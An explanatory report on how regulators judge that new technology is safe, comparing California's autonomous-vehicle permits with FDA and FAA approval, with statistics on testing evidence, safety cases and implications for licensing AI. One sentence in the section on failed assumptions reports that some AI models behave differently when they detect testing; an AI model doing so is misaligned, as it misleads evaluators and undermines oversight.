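# How regulators judge whether a new technology has been shown to be safe, and what their record predicts for licensing AI

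## What does a "satisfy us that it is safe" rule ask a regulator to do?

Governments control dangerous products in two main ways. They can let a company sell first and hold it responsible for harm afterwards, through lawsuits, fines and recalls. Or they can forbid the product until an agency approves it, as the United States does with new aircraft and many medical devices, and as California does with driverless cars. Laws of the second kind sometimes don't specify how safe the product must be or what evidence would prove it. Such a law is an open-ended safety mandate, which allows the product into use only if the agency is satisfied that it is safe. *An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) lists several proposals, some in draft legislation, to license the most capable AI systems ("frontier models") in a similar way.

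California's law on autonomous vehicles, section 38750(e)(1) of the state's Vehicle Code, is a clear example of such a mandate. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the section in full in *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve an application once the manufacturer has complied with the department's regulations and has supplied the information and finished the testing needed to "satisfy the department" that its vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". The legislature listed some things that every application must contain, but these are mostly equipment, insurance and a promise to meet existing vehicle standards, and none of them sets a level of driving performance.

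Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a more structured test. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the agency sorts devices into three classes by how much control it takes to give "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and that they work. The riskiest devices, in class III, need approval before sale. Under a neighbouring section of the Code, the FDA must refuse approval if it finds "a lack of a showing of reasonable assurance that such device is safe" when people use it as the label directs. A matching clause covers effectiveness.

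The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Section 21.21 of the federal aviation rules (*Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition, current to June 2026) requires the FAA to make two findings first. It must find that the design meets a long list of airworthiness requirements, and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category of aircraft. The second finding covers dangers that the list misses.

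### What the wording leaves open

In *Developing Danger*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2014) divides the difficulty into five questions: what is reasonable safety, what is reasonable assurance of it, who gives the assurance, who has the burden of proof, and who decides? In all three regimes the agency decides, but the answers to the other questions vary a good deal.

| | California DMV | FDA (class III devices) | FAA (aircraft designs) |
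|---|---|---|---|
| Safe compared with what? | Not stated | The device's own benefit to health | Existing airworthiness rules, plus a catch-all with no benchmark |
| Safe for whom, and where? | Public roads in general | Intended users, under the conditions on the label | The category the applicant requests |
| Proved how? | Whatever information and testing satisfy the department | "Valid scientific evidence" | Design data, test reports and computations |
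| Who must prove it? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The applicant, though the FAA makes the catch-all finding |

The most important omission in California's statute is a benchmark for how safe a driverless car must be. A driverless car might crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, rested one. Or it might reduce deaths overall but occasionally hit something that any attentive person would have avoided. In either case, the DMV could approve or refuse the car without violating the statute.

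Unusually, the FDA counts benefit as part of safety. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures*, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, so a hazardous device can pass if it treats something worse. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves the agency to interpret "reasonable". The FAA judges safety against its own rules. If a design misses a requirement, other features can compensate by providing an equivalent level of safety. If no suitable rule exists for a novel feature, the FAA writes one, called a special condition, which must reach the level of safety set by the existing rules.

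The regulator must also decide whom the product has to be safe for. Driverless cars share public roads with many people who never chose to ride in one, and the California legislature gave no guidance on how to judge a vehicle that protects its passengers but increases the risk to pedestrians. The FDA has a narrower task. It judges a device for its intended users and must rely on the conditions of use in the proposed label, unless the label is false or misleading. A maker can therefore reduce what it has to prove by claiming less for the device.

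California's standard of proof is nearly circular, because enough testing is whatever testing satisfies the department. The manufacturer must certify that it has tested on public roads and has followed the department's testing standards, "if any". The DMV's approval rule, in the California Code of Regulations (2018), simply repeats the "satisfy the department" wording. The FDA's rules go further by specifying what kinds of evidence count. Valid scientific evidence can range from well-controlled investigations to reports of significant human experience with a marketed device, but it excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. But the rules set no minimum number of patients and no maximum rate of injury, and the FDA decides whether the evidence as a whole is adequate.

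The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In all three regimes it falls mainly on the applicant. The FDA can refuse a class III device because the manufacturer has not shown reasonable assurance of safety, without proving that the device is dangerous. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the manufacturer must ensure that valid evidence exists and submit it. An FAA applicant must show that it complies with every applicable requirement and explain how it showed this. The burden is less clear for the catch-all requirement that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. For most aircraft the FAA makes that finding itself, and section 21.21 does not specify what the applicant must submit to support it. For small, simple "primary category" aircraft, the applicant must also certify in writing that the requirement is met.

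But an applicant that meets the test has a right to approval, so none of the three agencies can reject a product it accepts as safe merely because it dislikes the product. The FDA must normally decide within 180 days, while Section 38750 sets no deadline for the DMV. If the FDA refuses an application, it must give its reasons and, where practicable, tell the applicant how to fix the application.

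### Other ways to write a safety rule

Lawmakers can write more specific rules than this. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written by a committee studying high-hazard industries, sorts safety rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one part of a danger or the danger as a whole. The driverless car and aviation laws include some of the narrower types alongside their open-ended tests.

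A design rule prescribes a feature. California, for example, requires a cabin indicator that shows when the vehicle is driving itself, and a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. An inspector can check both without judging how well the car drives. But design rules can lock in old technology. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* gives the example of a camera and screen that replace the side-view mirror. Europeans could buy it from 2016, but Americans still could not when the paper was written, because US regulators had to judge it by parameters written for mirrors.

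A performance rule sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. For example, twin-engine airliners need special approval to fly far from any airport. For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from one, manufacturers must issue service information to keep the world fleet's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns at or below one per 50,000 engine-hours. Beyond 180 minutes, the limit is half that.

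A management rule requires a company to follow a process. The FAA lets some aircraft start flying such long routes early in their service life if the manufacturer runs a system for reporting, tracking and resolving problems during at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes growing interest in such rules and warns against calling them "performance-based", since a company can follow the process and still get a bad result.

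Finally, a general duty tells a company to avoid harm without prescribing how. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of a duty to keep a workplace free from recognized hazards. A "satisfy us" rule is similarly broad, but it requires a licensing agency to predict whether harm will occur, while a court usually applies a general duty after an accident, when it has a particular failure to examine.

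### What the applicant knows and the agency does not

The National Academies committee noted that sources of risk can be complex and unknown to the regulator, which is one reason to leave a standard open. The company is better placed to know them because its engineers chose the design, watched earlier versions fail and decided which tests to run. Carpenter and Ezell describe a formal model in which the firm starts with a more precise estimate of its product's quality than the regulator has, although both see the result of every experiment. They acknowledge that real regulators see less, since a company running a drug trial may have access to records that the FDA lacks.

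Approval regulation is a partial remedy. Under it, nobody may sell or use a product until a government agency approves it on evidence that the maker supplies. Carpenter and Ezell stress that it combines mandatory testing with a veto. A rule that only requires firms to report test results is weaker. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, required developers of certain AI models to report test results, but no approval depended on them. When approval does depend on the results, a firm has reason to test more, because the agency's standard is likely to be higher than its own. A firm that plans to submit more products also has reason to keep the agency's trust.

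The remedy works only under certain conditions. Those that Carpenter and Ezell list, mainly from drug regulation, include a product and a firm that the agency can identify, tests that measure the relevant risks, and testing and development that outsiders can observe. Drug reviewers generally know which harms to look for. They have established measurements for liver damage, for example, and trials large enough for ordinary statistics. An agency may be able to veto a new technology without having established ways to measure its risks.

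A regulator in that position can fall back on a proxy, something easier to check than safety itself, such as miles driven, a completed form or likeness to an approved product. The rate of engine shutdowns is a fairly good proxy because an engine failure can lead to an accident. But a company can truthfully sign California's certificate of road testing whatever the tests found, so the certificate is a poor proxy.

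That certificate is also a self-certification, a signed statement by the applicant that its own product meets a requirement. FAA applicants sign one too, but they also submit evidence. The certifications are the only contents of an application that California's statute specifies.

A safety case requires more of the applicant. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. In a paper also called *Developing Danger*, Walker Smith (2011) advocated roughly this kind of licensing, with developers first defining reasonable risk and then demonstrating that they meet that standard. This approach lets developers keep their flexibility and gives the agency an argument it can challenge. But the agency still needs people who can recognize a bad argument, and the company is the first to propose what risk is acceptable.

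### Two ways to be wrong

An open-ended mandate leaves an agency to decide how to weigh the risk of approving something unsafe against the risk of blocking something safe. Let *p* be the probability that the product is unsafe, *H* the loss from approving an unsafe product and *L* the loss from blocking a safe one. Approval has the lower expected loss when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* < *L*/(*L* + *H*). If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the agency should approve only when it puts the chance that the product is unsafe below 10%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Section 38750 gives the DMV no guidance on *H* or *L*, so two conscientious officials could read the same file and reach different decisions.

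Congress gave the FDA somewhat more guidance. It told the agency to weigh benefit against risk and, when requesting more information, to consider the "least burdensome" way of showing reasonable assurance, which guards against needless refusals. Political pressure may well push the agency toward refusal, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified but the people whom a blocked product would have saved cannot.

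Agencies can also attach conditions to an approval. The DMV can require a driver in the seat of a vehicle that could operate without one, and the FDA can restrict how a company sells and distributes a device. Both agencies can also withdraw an approval, but that limits the damage from a mistake only if someone notices the harm in time.

### One generalist and two expert agencies

Of the three, only the motor vehicle department is fully a generalist. Its everyday work is licensing drivers and registering vehicles. The legislature seems to have expected it to need help, since the statute allows it to consult the Highway Patrol, the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies and anyone else with expertise in automotive safety or autonomous system design. The FDA and the FAA are expert bodies. When an FDA advisory panel reviews a device, for instance, federal law requires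 at least two voting members with relevant clinical expertise and one who knows the technology.

The FDA and the FAA still belong in the comparison because their expertise comes largely from products they have already seen. The FAA's rules provide for special conditions when a product has a "novel or unusual design feature" that its standards do not adequately cover, and an FDA reviewer may know a disease thoroughly but have no settled way to test a new kind of software for it. If these agencies also turn to proxies when they assess something new, a shortage of experts cannot fully explain California's use of them. If they do not, expertise probably matters a lot. The comparison is rough because the three agencies also differ in their legal powers, their resources and the harm that a single bad approval can do.

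## How much evidence would prove a new technology safe?

An agency that must be convinced that a product is safe needs to know how strongly a clean record supports that conclusion. Simple statistics show that for rare harms, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose a product has the same small chance *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance at 5%:

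(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound, and this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with a procedure. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

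### Counting miles

One of the mileage thresholds in California's rules for driverless cars is 50,000 miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, the upper bound on the crash rate of a car that covers that distance without a crash is 3/50,000, or about one crash per 17,000 miles. Human drivers crash far less often. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put the US rate in 2013 at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. If its maker could restart the count after every crash, the chance of a crash-free run within three attempts would be about 77%.

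Deaths are much rarer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first-quarter rates are usually lower than annual ones. With no deaths in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 5,500 times the human average.

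In 2013, the death rate with human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With one death along the way, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles.

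Their figures for harder questions are much larger. All the figures below use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
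| Rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, its successor, has since driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to measure changes in crash and injury rates, especially if the improvement is large. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take roughly 16 million miles to show that a fleet had halved the injury rate, but about 1.1 billion to show that it had halved the death rate. Even 100 million miles without a single death would leave an upper bound on the death rate nearly three times the human average.

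But a company collects most of those miles after an agency has let it operate, so the agency can't use them to decide on the first approval. The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.08 in 2014, then rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. In 2025, state rates ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A car that matched the national average would be more than twice as deadly as Rhode Island's drivers. If a statute doesn't name a benchmark, the applicant has a good deal of room to pick a flattering one.

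### A billion flight hours

Aviation engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim of meeting that target. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying around the clock.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no known method let software engineers get around this arithmetic. Software doesn't wear out like hardware, and its faults are there from the start. But the inputs that trigger those faults arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random to a tester, who still has to wait for them.

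Extrapolating from debugging can still require impractically long testing. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again, then use a statistical model to project how quickly failures will become rarer. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

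Another shortcut is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers working apart can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testing may not expose the problem. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

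Their argument has an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than they run in use. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could reach the target in about 1.3 years. Flight controls handle around ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. Bev Littlewood came to a similar view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describing the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

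### When the assumptions fail

All of these figures assume that trials are independent, the product doesn't change and test conditions match real use. Each assumption is doubtful in practice, which usually makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

A self-driving car's miles are not independent evidence of safety if it keeps driving the same streets in the same weather. The ten-thousandth trip past a familiar junction adds little information about an unfamiliar one. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one unusual event, such as a flood or a citywide power cut, can disrupt hundreds of them at once. A regulator that treats each mile as independent will overestimate how much evidence it has.

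The assumption of an unchanged product is even harder to defend, because companies test partly to find faults and fix them. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), notes that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, a car that gets new driving software after 40,000 miles must start its count again from zero. That seems too harsh for a small repair that leaves most of the old code in place, but to count the old miles, the company needs an argument, based on something other than those miles, that the update did not introduce a new fault.

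Test conditions differ from real use, for example in having more daylight and better weather. Most developers of self-driving cars also test with a trained driver ready to take over. When the driver intervenes, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed, so part of the driving record is a reconstruction. Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the test itself makes their results less representative of real use.

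### What can fill the gap

Testing can't provide all the evidence a regulator needs. The most established alternative is analysis of the design. An engineer can measure how often a single hydraulic pump fails, then calculate how often two separate pumps will fail together, assuming they fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for hardware with separate housings and power supplies, although they note that nobody can prove the independence. For software, the nearest equivalent is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. The proofs also require a specification, and nobody has written a complete one for recognising a pedestrian.

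Prior experience can help too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating existing knowledge openly and combining it with the test results, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". In the simplest version, earlier knowledge counts as *m* additional failure-free miles, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* + *m*). For 50,000 test miles to support a claim of human-level safety on deaths, *m* would have to be about 273 million. An agency that accepts the claim is relying almost entirely on the prior, so it should put nearly all its effort into examining where the prior came from.

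A regulator can also widen exposure in stages. After *n* miles without a failure, the rule of three puts the worst plausible failure rate at 3/*n*, so another *n* miles at that rate would produce about three failures. If the agency doubles the permitted mileage after each stage without a failure, the worst plausible number of failures in the next stage stays at about three, however large the fleet becomes. A fleet that started at 50,000 miles would pass 275 million after thirteen doublings. Kalra and Paddock favour pilot studies for a similar reason, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in.

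The drawback of staged release is that the public takes part in the experiment. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that early release might make the cars better sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes by cars that are not ready could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. Staging also works only if the agency learns of failures quickly and can reverse a stage. That is easier with a few hundred cars in one city than with a product that anyone can copy.

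### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A driverless car company might set the objective of injuring fewer people per mile than human drivers do, limited to one city in dry weather. It could offer road miles as evidence on common crashes, simulations for rare ones and engineering analysis for brake failure. A reviewer could question a particular step, such as whether the simulator reproduces glare on a camera.

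Britain's nuclear licensing regime required safety cases from 1965, and regulations extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that writing detailed rules for each technology had become impractical, so the burden of demonstrating safety moved to the operators, who understood their own systems.

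The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those extracts attribute the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The judgment that it was safe therefore rested almost entirely on a prior that nobody had examined.

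Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. The engineers and crews who operated the aircraft took no part, and very few knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, about 40% of the identified risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. Haddon-Cave complains more broadly that military safety cases had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for reasons it might not be.

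Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a serious objection to using safety cases for licensing, because an applicant always wants to conclude that the technology is safe. Carelessness isn't the only cause. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

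Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them instead of industry. That would be hard to copy in approval regulation, where the applicant supplies the evidence. Haddon-Cave also endorses a warning by the safety researcher Tim Kelly that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. A more practical remedy would be for the licensing agency to supply the challenger, and it could also require the applicant to list the evidence against its own case.

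Reform has been only partly successful. The Military Aviation Authority kept safety cases after the Nimrod inquiry, but according to its manual, they are still all too often collections of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it. Defenders reply that this is bad practice, which experienced regulators already know how to avoid. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, makes this argument against Nancy Leveson, a leading critic of safety cases, saying that mature regimes such as Britain's have already adopted most of her recommendations. But he concedes that major accidents are too rare to isolate the effect of safety cases from other influences on safety. Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, suggests that it would be more practical to study the intermediate steps by which a safety case should reduce risk. Without waiting for an accident, researchers could check, for instance,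 how often a review uncovers a hazard that the designers had missed.

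## How did California turn "satisfy the department" into a permit for driverless cars?

In 2012, California's Senate Bill 1298 added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code, requiring the Department of Motor Vehicles to write regulations for autonomous vehicles. The department began with the easier rules, for testing with a driver behind the wheel. It adopted them in 2014, and by March 2017, 23 manufacturers were testing under them. Rules for deployment, which means operating the cars outside a testing programme, were harder to write because the department first had to work out what would satisfy it. It adopted deployment rules in 2018 and rewrote them in April 2026.

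### The outside test that never happened

A draft from December 2015 would have left much of the judgement to independent testers, who would have put each manufacturer's vehicles through a demonstration drive and certified that they had performed well enough for public streets. No such testers existed, so the plan depended on someone creating the profession.

The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains why the department dropped the idea. The department held two workshops, and many commenters said it would be difficult to design a demonstration that gave any assurance of safety. The department concluded that it could not write pass/fail criteria for all the testers to use, and that the results would be inconsistent without them.

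That is a good objection to outside testing, but it applies equally to the department's own review, because an agency that can't say what counts as a pass can't judge the result, whoever runs the test. DMV examiners can judge human learners on a short drive because they can assume that anyone who merges and parks competently will also recognise a child or a fire engine, but nobody could assume that of a computer in 2017.

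The department's March 2017 proposal also required manufacturers to send California a copy of the 15-point "safety assessment letter" described in NHTSA's 2016 guidance on automated vehicles. The department regarded the letter as further evidence of a robust design and testing process, although NHTSA had not yet settled how companies would submit one. *Autonomous Driving in California* (2017), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, described the proposal as self-certification "without any third party check" and called it a very positive development for the industry.

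In September 2017, NHTSA indicated that it would not require the safety assessment. A month later the California DMV removed its own requirement, as it explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017). Under the final rules, a company had to submit a safety assessment only if it had already published one.

The department had now given up two outside checks without finding a replacement, and it does not seem to have been especially confident about the cars. Government Technology's *California's Revised Driverless Vehicle Rules Nix Human Driver Requirement* reported in March 2017 that the department was reluctant to call itself "comfortable" with the technology's progress, even as it dropped an earlier requirement for a licensed driver on board.

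### What a manufacturer had to submit in 2018

Section 228.06 of the 2018 rules, in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the application for a deployment permit. The manufacturer paid $3,275 and identified the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. It certified that the car could not drive itself outside that domain. It also listed conditions the car could not handle reliably, such as snow or fog, and described how the car would react to them.

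Several of the other certificates used existing rules as a proxy for safety. The manufacturer certified that its technology met federal safety standards, "if any", but there were no federal standards for autonomous technology. It also certified that it had designed the technology to obey traffic law, though a car designed to stop at red lights may still fail to detect one. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2018 rules, the California DMV reasoned that traffic laws exist to make driving safe, so this certificate helped the department meet its duty under the statute.

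The most important certificate is in section 228.06(a)(11). The manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and "is satisfied" from the results that they are safe for deployment on California's roads, whereas the statute had called for testing that would satisfy the department. A manufacturer that sincerely but wrongly believed its car was safe could sign this certificate truthfully.

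The manufacturer had to submit some evidence with its certificate. For cars that had driven themselves in testing, it had to summarise where they had driven, how many miles they had covered and how it had validated their performance. It also had to report every collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property, with the cause and any fix. The department said it wanted this summary to substantiate the testing behind the certificate. But the rules set no minimum mileage or maximum collision rate, so the summary could show that a car had been tested but not whether it had passed.

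Under section 228.08, the department had 30 business days to tell a manufacturer that its application was incomplete. Once the application was complete, the department had another 30 to point out deficiencies in the content. Neither limit applied to the final decision. The department had to approve the application if the manufacturer had submitted everything required and, "based on the submitted information and certifications", had done the testing necessary to satisfy the department that the vehicles were safe.

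The department had to judge safety from a file in which the only direct statement on the subject was the manufacturer's own assurance that it was satisfied. The department could refuse a permit over any act or omission that it thought created a safety risk, but the rules gave its staff no benchmark for the test results. To refuse a complete application on safety grounds, they would have had to overrule the company's engineers using the company's own account of its data.

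The department's explanations suggest that it did not expect to do this often. It wrote that the review process had "worked in other department programs", and listed commercial driver licences, motor carrier permits and Clean Air Decals (stickers for low-emission cars). But it was defending the deadlines and the procedure for correcting applications, and it allowed 30 days, rather than the 10 usual in some programmes, because these applications contained more documents.

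A commenter suggested that companies give the state a copy of the data their driving algorithms use, such as electronic maps. The California DMV replied that collecting algorithms would mean taking highly confidential business information, which was "unnecessary since manufacturers are providing the certifications". The DMV was accepting the certifications in place of evidence that could have tested them.

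A lack of expertise is the obvious explanation for this, but probably not the only one. Carmakers in the United States already certified their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and federal law leaves those standards to NHTSA. The department cited this division of responsibility in 2017 and said it was using federal rules and guidelines as a basis for meeting its own obligations. A state agency staffed by robotics engineers would have faced the same division and the same lack of a federal standard for automated driving, though it could have asked much better questions about the testing summary.

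### Who reads the applications

The department does not appear to have published how many people review applications or what training they have. Its rules set no qualifications for the officials who decide whether a car can operate without a test driver, though they are quite detailed about the test drivers themselves. A test driver must, for example, have held a licence for the previous three years, with at most one violation point.

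The closest thing to a staffing figure is a cost table the department published in October 2017 to justify raising the testing permit fee from $150 to $3,600. The table lists staff costs of $158,843 for 60 permits, or $2,647 each, and the department said the fee covered all the work of processing and reviewing an application. If an hour of staff time cost between $60 and $100, $2,647 would pay for 26 to 44 hours per permit, and all 60 permits would occupy about one to one and a half full-time employees.

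This is a rough estimate for testing permits, not deployment. The fee for a deployment application was $3,275 in 2018 and has not changed under the 2026 rules, although the application now contains far more technical material. The statute allows the department to recover its reasonable costs through fees. The department may pay for a deeper review from another budget, but the unchanged fee is no evidence that it planned for one.

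### Staged permits and more miles

The department proposed its new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on April 28, 2026. The rules ended a ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off California's roads, and that the department had been working on a framework for these trucks since then.

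A company now moves through three stages: testing with a driver, testing without one and then deployment. It must complete a minimum mileage before each move, and again before certain changes to its permit. These are the figures in the final text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

| Autonomous miles on public roads | Light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a test driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
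| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a major change to the permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

A driverless truck needs 500,000 test miles in each of two phases, or a million in total. Short summaries of the rules can understate this, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* does when it mentions "up to 500,000 testing miles". Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states if they give California the same reports on them. A driverless car needs 100,000 miles in total, and a light vehicle that still requires a person in the driver's seat can skip the driverless phase.

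The car thresholds are easy to meet. Twenty cars that each drove 100 miles a day would reach the 50,000-mile minimum in 25 days, and even a perfect record over that distance would be little evidence of how often they would have serious crashes. The rules also don't limit how many collisions the cars can have during those miles.

The miles must cover the whole intended operational design domain, so a company can't collect them all on one easy road. An applicant for a driverless permit must now also submit the past year's NHTSA collision reports, along with data on hard braking and on cars that got stuck in a traffic lane. The department can ask for any other information it considers necessary. This gives a capable reviewer much more to work with than the 2018 summary did, although the rules still don't specify what results would be bad enough for the department to refuse a permit.

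A permit holder must apply again before making certain changes. In 2018 these were a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour, and the removal of a restriction such as "not in fog". The 2026 rules added new vehicle models and changes to the days or hours of operation.

New driving software isn't on the list of changes that need the department's approval. The manufacturer certifies that it will update the software as necessary to improve safety, and a routine update doesn't need a new application. This makes urgent repairs easier, but an update can also change how a car behaves at every junction in the city. A company may be able to replace much of its driving software without the approval and additional 25,000 test miles it would need to run the same cars an hour later at night.

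### A description of the safety case

The biggest addition in 2026 was the safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue that its engineering has ensured that the driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The same phrase replaced "safe to operate" in the test for approving a permit. The new wording is more candid about the fact that some risk will remain, but neither the rules nor the statute sets a benchmark for how much is acceptable.

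The argument has to cover five subjects: functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The first concerns parts that break, and the second concerns parts that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that low sun can blind. The department also lists 14 topics to address, from fleet maintenance to the delay between a car and its remote assistant. It based this list on best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

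The applicant submits only a "comprehensive description" of the safety case. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that the description should show how the evidence supports the argument, and that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". It said it did not prescribe a method because no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving and engineers use several recognised approaches. It therefore asks each manufacturer to state which standards and methods it applied.

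The second reason is stronger than the first. If engineers disagree about the right standard, a department that picked one could easily lock in a poor choice. But the volume of evidence is a reason to hire more reviewers or inspect a sample. A description can reveal a gap in the argument, such as a hazard the company never mentions. It is much less likely to reveal that a simulation was unrealistic or engineers left out an awkward test result. The department can ask for the underlying evidence, but its staff have to suspect a problem first.

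Section 228.08(a)(15) of the new rules also keeps the old certificate, which requires the manufacturer to certify that it "is satisfied" that its vehicles are safe. Approval still depends on testing that satisfies the department "based on the submitted information and certifications". The department has far more information than before, but nearly all of it comes from the applicant.

Outside experts could change that. Under the new rules, the California DMV "may" consult them when it reviews a safety case. Some commenters worried about trade secrets, and the department answered that contracts would bind the experts to confidentiality. It added that the legislature had encouraged it to consult specialists when writing the regulations, and argued that judging compliance takes the same expertise.

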